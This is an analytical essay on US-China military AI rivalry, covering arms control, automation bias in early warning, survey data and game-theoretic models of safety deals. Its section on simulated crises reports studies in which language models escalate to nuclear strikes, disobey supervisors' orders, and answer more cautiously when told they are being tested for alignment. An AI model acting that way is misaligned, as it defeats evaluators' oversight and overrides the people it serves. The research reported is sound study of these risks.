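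The Cold War suggests that rivals can ease the dilemma without ending their rivalry. Kreps writes that from 1945 to 1962 deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. Brundage adds that the superpowers later reached a fairly stable balance, after long investment in diplomacy, contacts between their militaries and confidence-building measures. They kept competing throughout. Brundage doubts there will be as much time with AI, which can change the strategic situation within months.

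In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation". Lonergan thinks the US and Chinese governments both see a trade-off between competing with each other and reducing the risks they share. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of the other side leaves them no choice.

### Nobody could check the limits

A government might hold back if it knew that its rival was doing the same, but Vaynman and Volpe think it usually could not know. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Inspectors can check a nuclear power plant while learning little about the host country's armed forces, but to check an AI system they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the military uses it. That would expose both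 commercial and military secrets.

Brundage is more hopeful about checking the largest models. Training them takes huge computing centres and chips that only a few companies can make, and outsiders could monitor both. But Brundage agrees that nobody could check every smaller system, and much of the software in drones and command posts is likely to be small.

The argument is therefore strong against any general limit on military AI, but weaker against other kinds of restraint. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable as military, for instance with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They think even competitors have an interest in this, because a buildup deters rivals more when they can observe it. They leave the cartel's rules to later research. A government can also hold its own weapons to a testing standard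 without checking anyone else's.

### What talk of a race does to the rules

Some critics think the belief in a race is itself harmful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how politicians and companies use this belief to argue against regulation. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month gained does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would.

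The examples are mostly American. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI warned in a submission to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

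Abiri argues that dropping safeguards would not help a country win the AI race, though the article does not dispute that there is one. It gives three reasons. First, leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Second, good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards did for electric cars. Third, weaker oversight makes everyone less secure, because it helps propagandists and makers of biological weapons and eventually leads companies to deploy systems they cannot control.

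The point about short leads is less decisive than it looks. McGuire's more recent estimate of an eight-month American lead is compatible with a small gap in test scores, since a model that is months behind may perform almost as well. Abiri concludes that such a brief advantage is not worth a lasting loss of safety. Hegseth could reply that a country must keep renewing a lead that disappears in months. To choose between them, one would need to know how long safeguards take and how much harm they prevent. Abiri's evidence on this comes from civilian regulation, such as emissions rules for car makers, which is a poor guide to testing missiles.

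The article is more persuasive about how a race sustains itself. If the United States drops a safeguard because it expects China to do the same, China has a new reason to drop its own. Each government can then cite the other's decision as proof that it had no choice.

### What people in nine countries accept

Leaders might also have little choice if frightened voters demanded military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested part of this idea with an online Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three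 were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

Respondents also rated how much they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world. Three more questions measured confidence in the international order: whether international rules help to secure peace, whether they have spread prosperity, and whether the order can manage global crises. The table gives average answers, all on scales from 1 to 7.

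| Country | Support, all six uses | Support, autonomous lethal system | Trust in US | Trust in China | Trust in Russia | Confidence in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 3.22 | 6.17 | 4.48 | 5.66 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 4.02 | 2.85 | 2.70 | 5.14 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 3.07 | 3.59 | 2.59 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 4.79 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 2.76 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 4.32 |
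| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.64 | 2.90 | 2.51 | 5.09 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.11 | 4.91 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 2.92 | 2.80 | 1.79 | 5.13 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 1.95 | 4.87 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people on average leaned towards accepting military AI. People in every country rated the autonomous lethal system lowest, but it scored below 4 only in Britain. Americans strongly agreed, at 6.05 on average, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, yet they gave an average of 4.31 to a system that does so. The ranking of countries is rough, because people in different countries may use the scale differently, and most of the variation was between individuals in the same country.

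Jungherr and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the international order supported military AI slightly more, by about 0.1 points for each extra point of confidence, after adjusting for their other views. The researchers had expected the opposite. They had also expected people who distrusted the major powers to be more supportive, but trust in Russia, the United States and China taken together made almost no difference. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, and trust in the United States was associated with more support among Americans and Britons. Trust in China had no clear connection with support anywhere, including in the United States and Taiwan.

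The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish attitude to military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more in favour of its military use. This could reflect the security dilemma, if they wanted their own side to have a dangerous technology first. It could also mean that they thought AI was important, and the survey data cannot show which explanation is right.

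Fear of China does not seem to be why Americans accept military AI, which weakens the idea that public opinion is pushing Washington into a race. The evidence is limited because it comes from a single point in time, leaves out Russia, Ukraine, Israel and India, and does not cover how quickly respondents think their armed forces should adopt AI.

### Rivalry and haste

Together, the four arguments strongly support the claim that countries will keep competing for better military AI, but they give much less support to the claim that a country must deploy systems before testing them properly.

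A military that rushes a new AI system into service may not gain much, because new technology rarely wins wars until a military has learned to use it, as Horowitz's example of Fulton's submarine suggests. Fearon makes a similar point about AGI, which might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, change the production lines and settle thousands of details before a military could fight with the swarm. Horowitz also describes a cycle in which people at first expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes, and later may trust it less than it deserves. The risk of automation bias is greatest for a military that rushes a system into service during the early period.

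Leaders can set ambitious goals for military AI without urging haste, at least in speeches. In July, Xi said the armed forces should build an intelligent military system "gradually", and he asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". Hegseth has much the same ambition but counts testing among the "blockers". Xi was probably thinking more of combat performance than of accidents, and a speech is poor evidence of what Chinese units do.

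Brundage gives the best reason to suspect that rivalry will lead to haste. AI companies used to hold some new models back for many months before release. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. Brundage expects armed forces to come under the same pressure, until the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states becomes "intolerable". States could still choose not to rush, but that would get harder as more of their competitors rushed.

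Countries also find it easier to refuse to compete when they feel secure. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. The United States has missile submarines at sea, so it can spend years testing an early-warning algorithm. It has less time to test a drone meant to defend Taiwan, because the drone would be useless if it arrived after an invasion.

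## Which accidents would rival powers both want to avoid?

Most military accidents hurt the side that has them. If a Chinese drone crashed into a Chinese frigate, American commanders would have no selfish reason to mind, and in wartime they would welcome it. The second premise of the 2021 argument, that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents, is therefore too broad. It is most plausible for accidents that could kill the other side's forces or make one nuclear power think that another was attacking it. Such an accident could lead to war if a system malfunctions, a commander trusts a system too much, or one side misreads what the other's machine did. A real crisis would probably involve more than one of these problems.

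### A system malfunctions

Machines failed in war long before AI, but AI systems' failures are unusually hard to foresee. Horowitz and Scharre, in their paper for CNAS, call these systems brittle. A system may outperform people in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change. A self-driving car, for example, can be safer than a human driver in some traffic and then kill someone in a situation a person would handle easily. Armed forces cannot test for every such situation, and their enemies will try to create new ones. Horowitz notes that a rival could hack an early-warning algorithm, feed it false signals or corrupt its training data.

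The best-known malfunction in a nuclear force happened in 1983 and involved no AI. The Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed an American nuclear attack on its way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine over his own judgement. Nobody can know, since his superiors might have doubted the warning too. The false alarm did no harm because at least one person between the sensor and the missiles was free to disbelieve it.

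AI could weaken that safeguard even if it made false alarms rarer. A government that trusted an algorithm completely might employ fewer watch officers, or none. If it kept them, they might stop questioning the algorithm's output.

### A commander trusts a system too much

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two separate accidents and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe made mistakes, and the organisation routinely went along with the automated settings. Crew members could have stopped the missiles but, unlike Petrov in the Soviet Union, they did not overrule the machine. The comparison is a little unfair, because a crew facing a real missile has very little time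 to think.

The victims in 2003 were on the same side as the missile crews, so the mistake did not risk a wider war. The United States and its rival would both have reason to fear the same mistake in peacetime if the target were a Chinese or Russian aircraft.

Simple arithmetic shows why a watch officer should doubt even a very good system. Suppose that an early-warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000. Suppose also that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in 10 million. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real system. The easiest way to see what an alarm means is to count over 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years:

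- On average there is one attack, which the system has a 99 percent chance of catching. That makes 0.99 true alarms.
- One hour in 10,000 brings a false alarm. That makes 1,000 false alarms.
- The chance that any particular alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000), or about 0.1 percent.

An officer who hears that the system catches 99 percent of attacks may conclude that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be real. That confuses the chance that the system will detect an attack with the chance that an alarm is real, and it overstates the danger about a thousandfold. Automation bias makes the mistake more likely. Experience does little to correct it, because the system is right in 9,999 of every 10,000 hours and so seems reliable, even though almost all of its alarms are false.

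The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.1% |
| The system gives one-tenth as many false alarms | 1% |
| A crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 10,000 per hour | 50% |
| A second, independent system with the same error rates also gives an alarm | 91% |

Even if better technology cut false alarms to a tenth, 99 percent of alarms would still be false. They would come about once in eleven years instead of once in fourteen months, so few officers would ever have experienced one. The danger is greater in a crisis, because the officer then has good reason to take an alarm seriously, and a false one looks exactly like a real one. The last row shows how much an officer can learn by checking a second source, but this works only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. Two algorithms trained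 on the same simulated attacks might well be wrong at the same time.

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people defer to machines in this way in an experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including America, China, Russia and several US allies. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see all of the aircraft's features.

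In most of the real rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the person could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its suggestion was correct.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice. The rate was presumably higher when the adviser disagreed with them, since otherwise they had no reason to switch. How often they switched on an algorithm's advice depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which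 people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

Skill also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. People followed a human adviser more readily than an algorithm when both were well tested, but the reverse was true when both were still in training. This is a concern for armed forces in a hurry to field AI, because it suggests that people trust an unfinished algorithm more than an analyst at the same stage.

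Switching makes sense when the advice is good, and some knowledge of AI seems to help people tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI, only about half of the switches that changed whether an answer was right went from wrong to right, which is no better than chance. Among those who had done badly in practice but had the most background, the figure was nearly 70 percent.

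Horowitz and Kahn used the general public because, they argued, fairly junior personnel do this kind of work and have no special reason to behave differently. That is debatable, since air-defence crews train for the task, but the Patriot accidents show that trained crews make such errors too. More importantly, the advisers in the experiment were often wrong, whereas a good early-warning system would be right for months at a time. An older experiment that Horowitz describes comes closer to that situation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task, and they did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

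Time pressure probably makes this worse. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched three or four percentage points more often. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI will also flood leaders with information during a crisis. A president with forty urgent summaries to read would have little choice but to trust the system that produced them.

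### One side misreads the other's machine

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a patrol in a disputed area that is ordered to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". People can follow that order and hold back if their instructions stop making sense, but an autonomous boat will carry out its programming regardless. Its commander cannot foresee every situation in which the programming would apply, so the boat can cause an accident without malfunctioning.

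If a crewed ship strikes a rival's vessel by mistake, the ship's captain can explain over the radio, and the captain's government can hold an inquiry. When an uncrewed boat does so, the rival sees only what the boat did. A government that blames its software is harder to believe, and proving the claim might require showing the rival how the software works. Horowitz gives this difficulty as one reason to agree in advance on how to handle such incidents.

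By 2021, drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, according to Horowitz and Scharre. Uncrewed vehicles could also calm a confrontation, because losing one kills no crew and so leaves no deaths to avenge. But leaders who expect this may send them on riskier missions, which would give the other side more actions to misread.

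Faster fighting would leave less time to clear up a misunderstanding. Some Chinese scholars call fighting that moves too fast for people to control a "battlefield singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Horowitz and Scharre treat this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. Horowitz adds that leaders who expected to lose a conventional war within hours might decide to launch nuclear weapons as soon as they got a warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire them. Either step would make a false alarm far more dangerous. But nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster war might change their plans less than these scenarios suggest.

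### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they have used language models to simulate them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) included accidents that the other side could mistake for deliberate escalation. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match it, from a ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action had been changed knew it was an accident.

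Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Players launched all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. In both accidents GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. It described the expanded strikes as "controlled" in its stated reasoning, but its opponent, Gemini, could see only an all-out attack.

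The games were violent even without the accidents. In 95 percent of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time. The ladder offered eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak was 900 with a deadline and 175 without one.

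Payne's scoring rules probably explain part of this. The player who escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain wins the game. A model that never makes a concession may simply be playing well. The rules include nothing comparable to the millions of deaths a real leader would have to consider.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and got a very different result. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to pick from a fixed list of responses. The models advised real countries and answered every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but chose to threaten their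 use in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

The models' advice was unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because some differences between countries may make strategic sense and they had no neutral standard to compare against.

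Other studies have found that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. In half of the trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and every model's average dropped. The chance of winning was the most important factor for 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it. A model may therefore give more cautious advice when an armed force openly tests it than when the force later uses it.

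In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The test was a board game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them guarantees victory at no risk.

Both older and newer language models have escalated conflicts in tests. Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated in simulated wargames, in ways that were hard to predict. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of twelve newer models in which better reasoning did not eliminate escalation, and some models disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

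Simulations cannot show that AI advisers would push their governments towards war. A government would be more likely to have a model draft options for officials than to let it choose one, and none of these experiments includes the officials. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so there is no way to tell whether the models were more aggressive or less consistent than people would have been. The gap between 95 percent of games and 2 percent of answers suggests that the set-up matters at least as much as the model.

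League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, staged a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, and say the source of AI escalation is still unknown. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that language models may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the escalation could come from the model acting as referee. Matlin wants governments to use these games to find faults in AI advisers, and not to guide policy unless someone can show, with auditable evidence, that doing so is safe.

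The simulations do support a more modest worry. A model can give a staff officer a confident recommendation that it would not repeat if asked again, and an officer prone to automation bias would not check by asking again.

### Will trust catch up with the technology?

Over-trust might be temporary. Horowitz's 2026 model compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it actually is, and divides the time after its introduction into three periods.

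Horowitz thinks AI threatens strategic stability most at first, when people expect too much of it. A military might hand early warning to an algorithm that is not ready, or take risks in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance capabilities.

Soldiers and commanders can also come to distrust a technology, often after accidents. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders and repeating rifles were already mature. More recently, soldiers who call for air support told researchers that they preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones with identical capabilities. Distrust also carries risks where nuclear weapons are involved, because a good algorithm might have exposed a false alarm that people believed.

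Finally, experience brings expectations into line with performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. Training can speed this up. Horowitz concedes that a little too much distrust may be useful in early warning, where believing a false alarm could do so much harm.

The model is more a way of organising the question than a finding. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test it on nuclear forces, and that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the cycle. The automation-bias experiment gives it only partial support. It compared people with different backgrounds instead of following the same people over time, and those who knew least were wary of AI, not overconfident.

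Armed forces also need a system to stay stable long enough to learn how much to trust it. Hegseth wants new models to reach American forces within 30 days of their release. An officer who has spent a year learning where one model fails may find that its replacement fails somewhere else. If models keep changing this way, armed forces could remain overconfident for much longer than they did with rifles or submarines.

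Horowitz expects nuclear powers that are sure of their second-strike capability to take the fewest risks during that period. A country that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to automate, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. The US Air Force's decision, while developing its B-21 bomber, not to let the aircraft carry nuclear weapons without a crew fits this expectation.

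A secure nuclear arsenal may not be enough to make a country cautious. Russia has one of the world's two largest arsenals, yet Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that it was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle to carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz's explanation is that Russia sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's, which might lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

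### How far is the interest shared?

Even if every government fears an accidental nuclear war, some may not want to reduce the risk as far as possible, and those that do may disagree about how to do it.

A country may accept some danger because risk can help it bargain. Thomas Schelling, whose work on bargaining underlies much of nuclear strategy, argued that a threat becomes more credible when the country making it limits its own ability to back down. Automation can impose that limit. Payne cites a 2025 study by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. The models in Payne's games reasoned similarly. After an accidental escalation, GPT-5.2 wrote that the accident "provides a 'madman' window", meaning that its opponent might now think it reckless and give way.

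A leader who uses the risk of an accident to coerce a rival still does not want the accident to happen. But the tactic works only if the rival believes it might, so the leader has a reason to refuse measures that would reassure the rival. Leaders mostly use this tactic in crises, though, so it is a poor reason to tolerate a faulty sensor in peacetime.

Fear of defeat is a more serious problem. Horowitz and Scharre, who believe rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents, concede that militaries arguably put safety second to keeping up with their rivals, and that the pressure is greatest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines and ballistic missiles that did not mature until after the war. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how America should respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions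 faster, "even if they're bad".

The Soviet Perimeter system shows that a state afraid of attack may accept a higher risk of an accident to preserve its ability to retaliate. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most say that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. This made some sense to a government that expected an American strike to kill its leaders, because the system would make retaliation much more likely while only slightly raising the chance of an accident.

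Any such accident would have harmed the United States too, even though it got none of the system's benefits. This is the best argument for talking to a rival about its nuclear systems, because a government deciding alone will give too little weight to the danger it creates for others. It is also a reason to expect the talks to be difficult. Horowitz thinks that the states least sure of their second-strike capability, whose systems would worry everyone else most, may be the least willing to promise human control. Biden and Xi made that promise in 2024, but it was less risky for their governments than it would be for those states.

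Some leaders may also fear their own officers. Horowitz argues that an autocrat who distrusts the armed forces could see algorithms as a way to make sure that an order to launch is carried out. Washington sees an officer like Petrov as a safeguard, but such a leader would see him as unreliable because he decides for himself whether to believe the warning system.

Finally, a government may agree that accidents are the danger but see AI as a way to prevent them. Tired, angry and badly trained people make mistakes in war, and Horowitz accepts that algorithms might make fewer and also give leaders earlier warning. Such a government would think that a rival's proposal to keep AI out of early warning would lead to more accidents.

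Whether that is right depends on the people as well as the software. Officers using the imaginary early-warning system might wrongly believe one false alarm in 1,000. A new system might give a tenth as many false alarms, but if officers trusted it more and believed one in 50, the number of false alarms believed would double. If they stayed as sceptical as before, that number would fall by nine-tenths. A government can find out which is happening in its own command posts by running exercises with false alarms, but it has no comparable way to find out what happens in its rival's.

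## When does a safety agreement pay for the country in the lead?

Two rivals can fear the same accident and still fail to agree on how to prevent it. Safety measures can take time or money or reduce military capability, so a country that adopts one alone may fall behind its rival. An agreement is worthwhile for the leading country if preventing accidents matters more to it than the time, money, capability and any part of its lead that it gives up.

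### A model with two countries

The numbers in this model are made up for illustration. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to adopt a safety measure, such as an extra year of testing for naval drones. Each adoption cuts both countries' expected accident losses by 2, since a faulty drone could start a fight that hurts both. Adopting also subtracts 1 from the adopter's payoff. If only one country adopts the measure, it loses 3 units of relative advantage and the other gains 3, because the other gets its drones to sea a year earlier. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

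| | China adopts | China does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **United States does not adopt** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

When both countries adopt testing, each gains 2 from its own testing and 2 from the other's, and gives up 1, for a net gain of 3. When the United States adopts it alone, it gains 2, gives up 1 and loses 3 units of advantage, for a net loss of 2. China then gains 2 from the safer American drones and 3 in advantage, and gives up nothing.

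This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. The United States does better by not adopting, whether China adopts (5 rather than 3) or not (0 rather than −2). China reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when both could have had 3.

The transfer of advantage creates this dilemma. Without that transfer, each country would adopt the measure regardless of what the other did, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival adopted and 1 instead of 0 if its rival did not. Neither would need a promise from the other or an inspection. A deal also makes no sense if the measure's cost is too high. At a cost of 5, both countries would get −1 if they both adopted it, compared with 0 if neither did.

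More generally, a country will adopt the measure on its own if the cost plus the transfer is less than 2, its gain from its own measure. Both countries gain from a deal if the cost is below 4, the gain to each when both adopt. When the cost is below 4 and the cost plus the transfer is above 2, a deal is worth having, but each side is tempted to cheat.

| Cost to the adopter | Advantage lost by adopting alone | Result |
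|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Each country adopts without a deal |
| 1 | 3 | Both gain from a deal, but each is tempted to cheat |
| 3 | 0 | Both gain from a deal, but each would rather leave the expense to the other |
| 5 | Any amount | No deal is worth having |

Countries can keep to a safety measure without enforcement if it doesn't shift their relative advantage and places little burden on them. Hotlines and rules for incidents at sea are the obvious candidates.

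Rivals face such choices year after year, so they can sustain a deal even when each is tempted to break it. Suppose each country adopts the measure as long as the other does, and stops for good if it catches the other cheating. Over ten years, a country that complies gets 30. A country that cheats from the start gets 5 a year until its rival notices and nothing afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if it escapes notice for more than six years. The threat of losing the deal can enforce it without a court, but only if each side can detect cheating soon enough. The threat also fails if a few years of cheating would produce a lead the other side could never make up.

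The two countries in the model start out equal. A country that is really ahead may lose some of its lead even when both sides comply, because the country with the worse drones catches up. If compliance shifted 1 unit a year from the United States to China, the United States would get 2 and China 4. The United States would still do better than with no deal, unless it cares only about the gap between them. If compliance shifted more than 3 units, the United States should refuse.

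A leader's decision also depends on whether it expects to keep its lead. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which both countries would declare large AI training runs in advance. Daley argues that a government would have no reason to join if it thought a big enough lead would last and prove decisive, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. McGuire's hope of stretching the American lead to eighteen months or more therefore gives Washington a reason to wait. A leader that expected its rivals to catch up would want limits sooner, while it could still shape them.

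Leaders have sometimes signed arms agreements to gain an advantage over a rival. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage. His example of a treaty whose supporters advanced all three is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American negotiators in the Cold War favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. An agreement on military AI could likewise suit the United States if it restricted a capability in which China is ahead.

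### What a lead buys in a race

A leader may be able to take more precautions and still win, even without an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

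A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to s − d, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the hostility. The two payoffs are equal when s = d/e. If the leader chose more safety than this, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

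With hostility at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader runs a 50 percent risk of disaster. It could remove that risk by either doubling its lead or halving the hostility, which gives some support to both sides of the American debate. Export controls make the race safer if they lengthen the lead, but a policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would leave the risk unchanged.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If hostility and μ are both 1 and all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

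The effect of knowledge is less obvious. The next table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Hostility (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
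| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest if no team knows anything about capabilities, including its own. But the United States and China already know a good deal about their own, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and they seldom win if skill matters a lot. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. Openness about capabilities therefore tends to raise the danger where skill matters most, though it can lower the danger when hostility is moderate and skimping on safety would make a large difference.

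This is an argument against some kinds of transparency, because a country that publishes how good its best systems are may frighten a close rival into rushing. But the teams in the model never see each other's precautions, so the model gives no reason for a country to hide how it tests its weapons. The model also doesn't rebut Kreps's argument for a more open race, that secrecy leads governments to misread each other, because it leaves out wars started by mistake.

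The model fits military AI only loosely. In it, one team wins a single prize, and a disaster harms every team equally. If Fearon is right that even a very advanced AI could not safely defeat a nuclear power, the prize is smaller, which would give the teams more reason to be cautious. Armed forces also keep fielding drones and planning software for decades, with no point at which one of them finally wins. The model is more relevant to the companies and governments competing to train the largest AI systems.

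### Why inspection is hard to accept

A threat to end a deal deters cheating only if each side can see what the other is doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. States refuse limits because inspectors checking for cheating also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the refusals, because a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

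In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. A deal is possible only if monitoring can be good enough that the first state expects to get caught if it cheats. The same monitoring must also reveal so little that the second state would not do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it had learned. If inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

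The trade-off between monitoring an agreement and protecting secrets is worse for some weapons than for others. Monitoring has to be more intrusive if a state can build the weapon quickly, in many places, or in forms that look civilian. Monitoring also reveals more if inspectors have to enter sites that hold other secrets. If each state can learn enough with its own spies and satellites, it needs no inspectors and the trade-off disappears.

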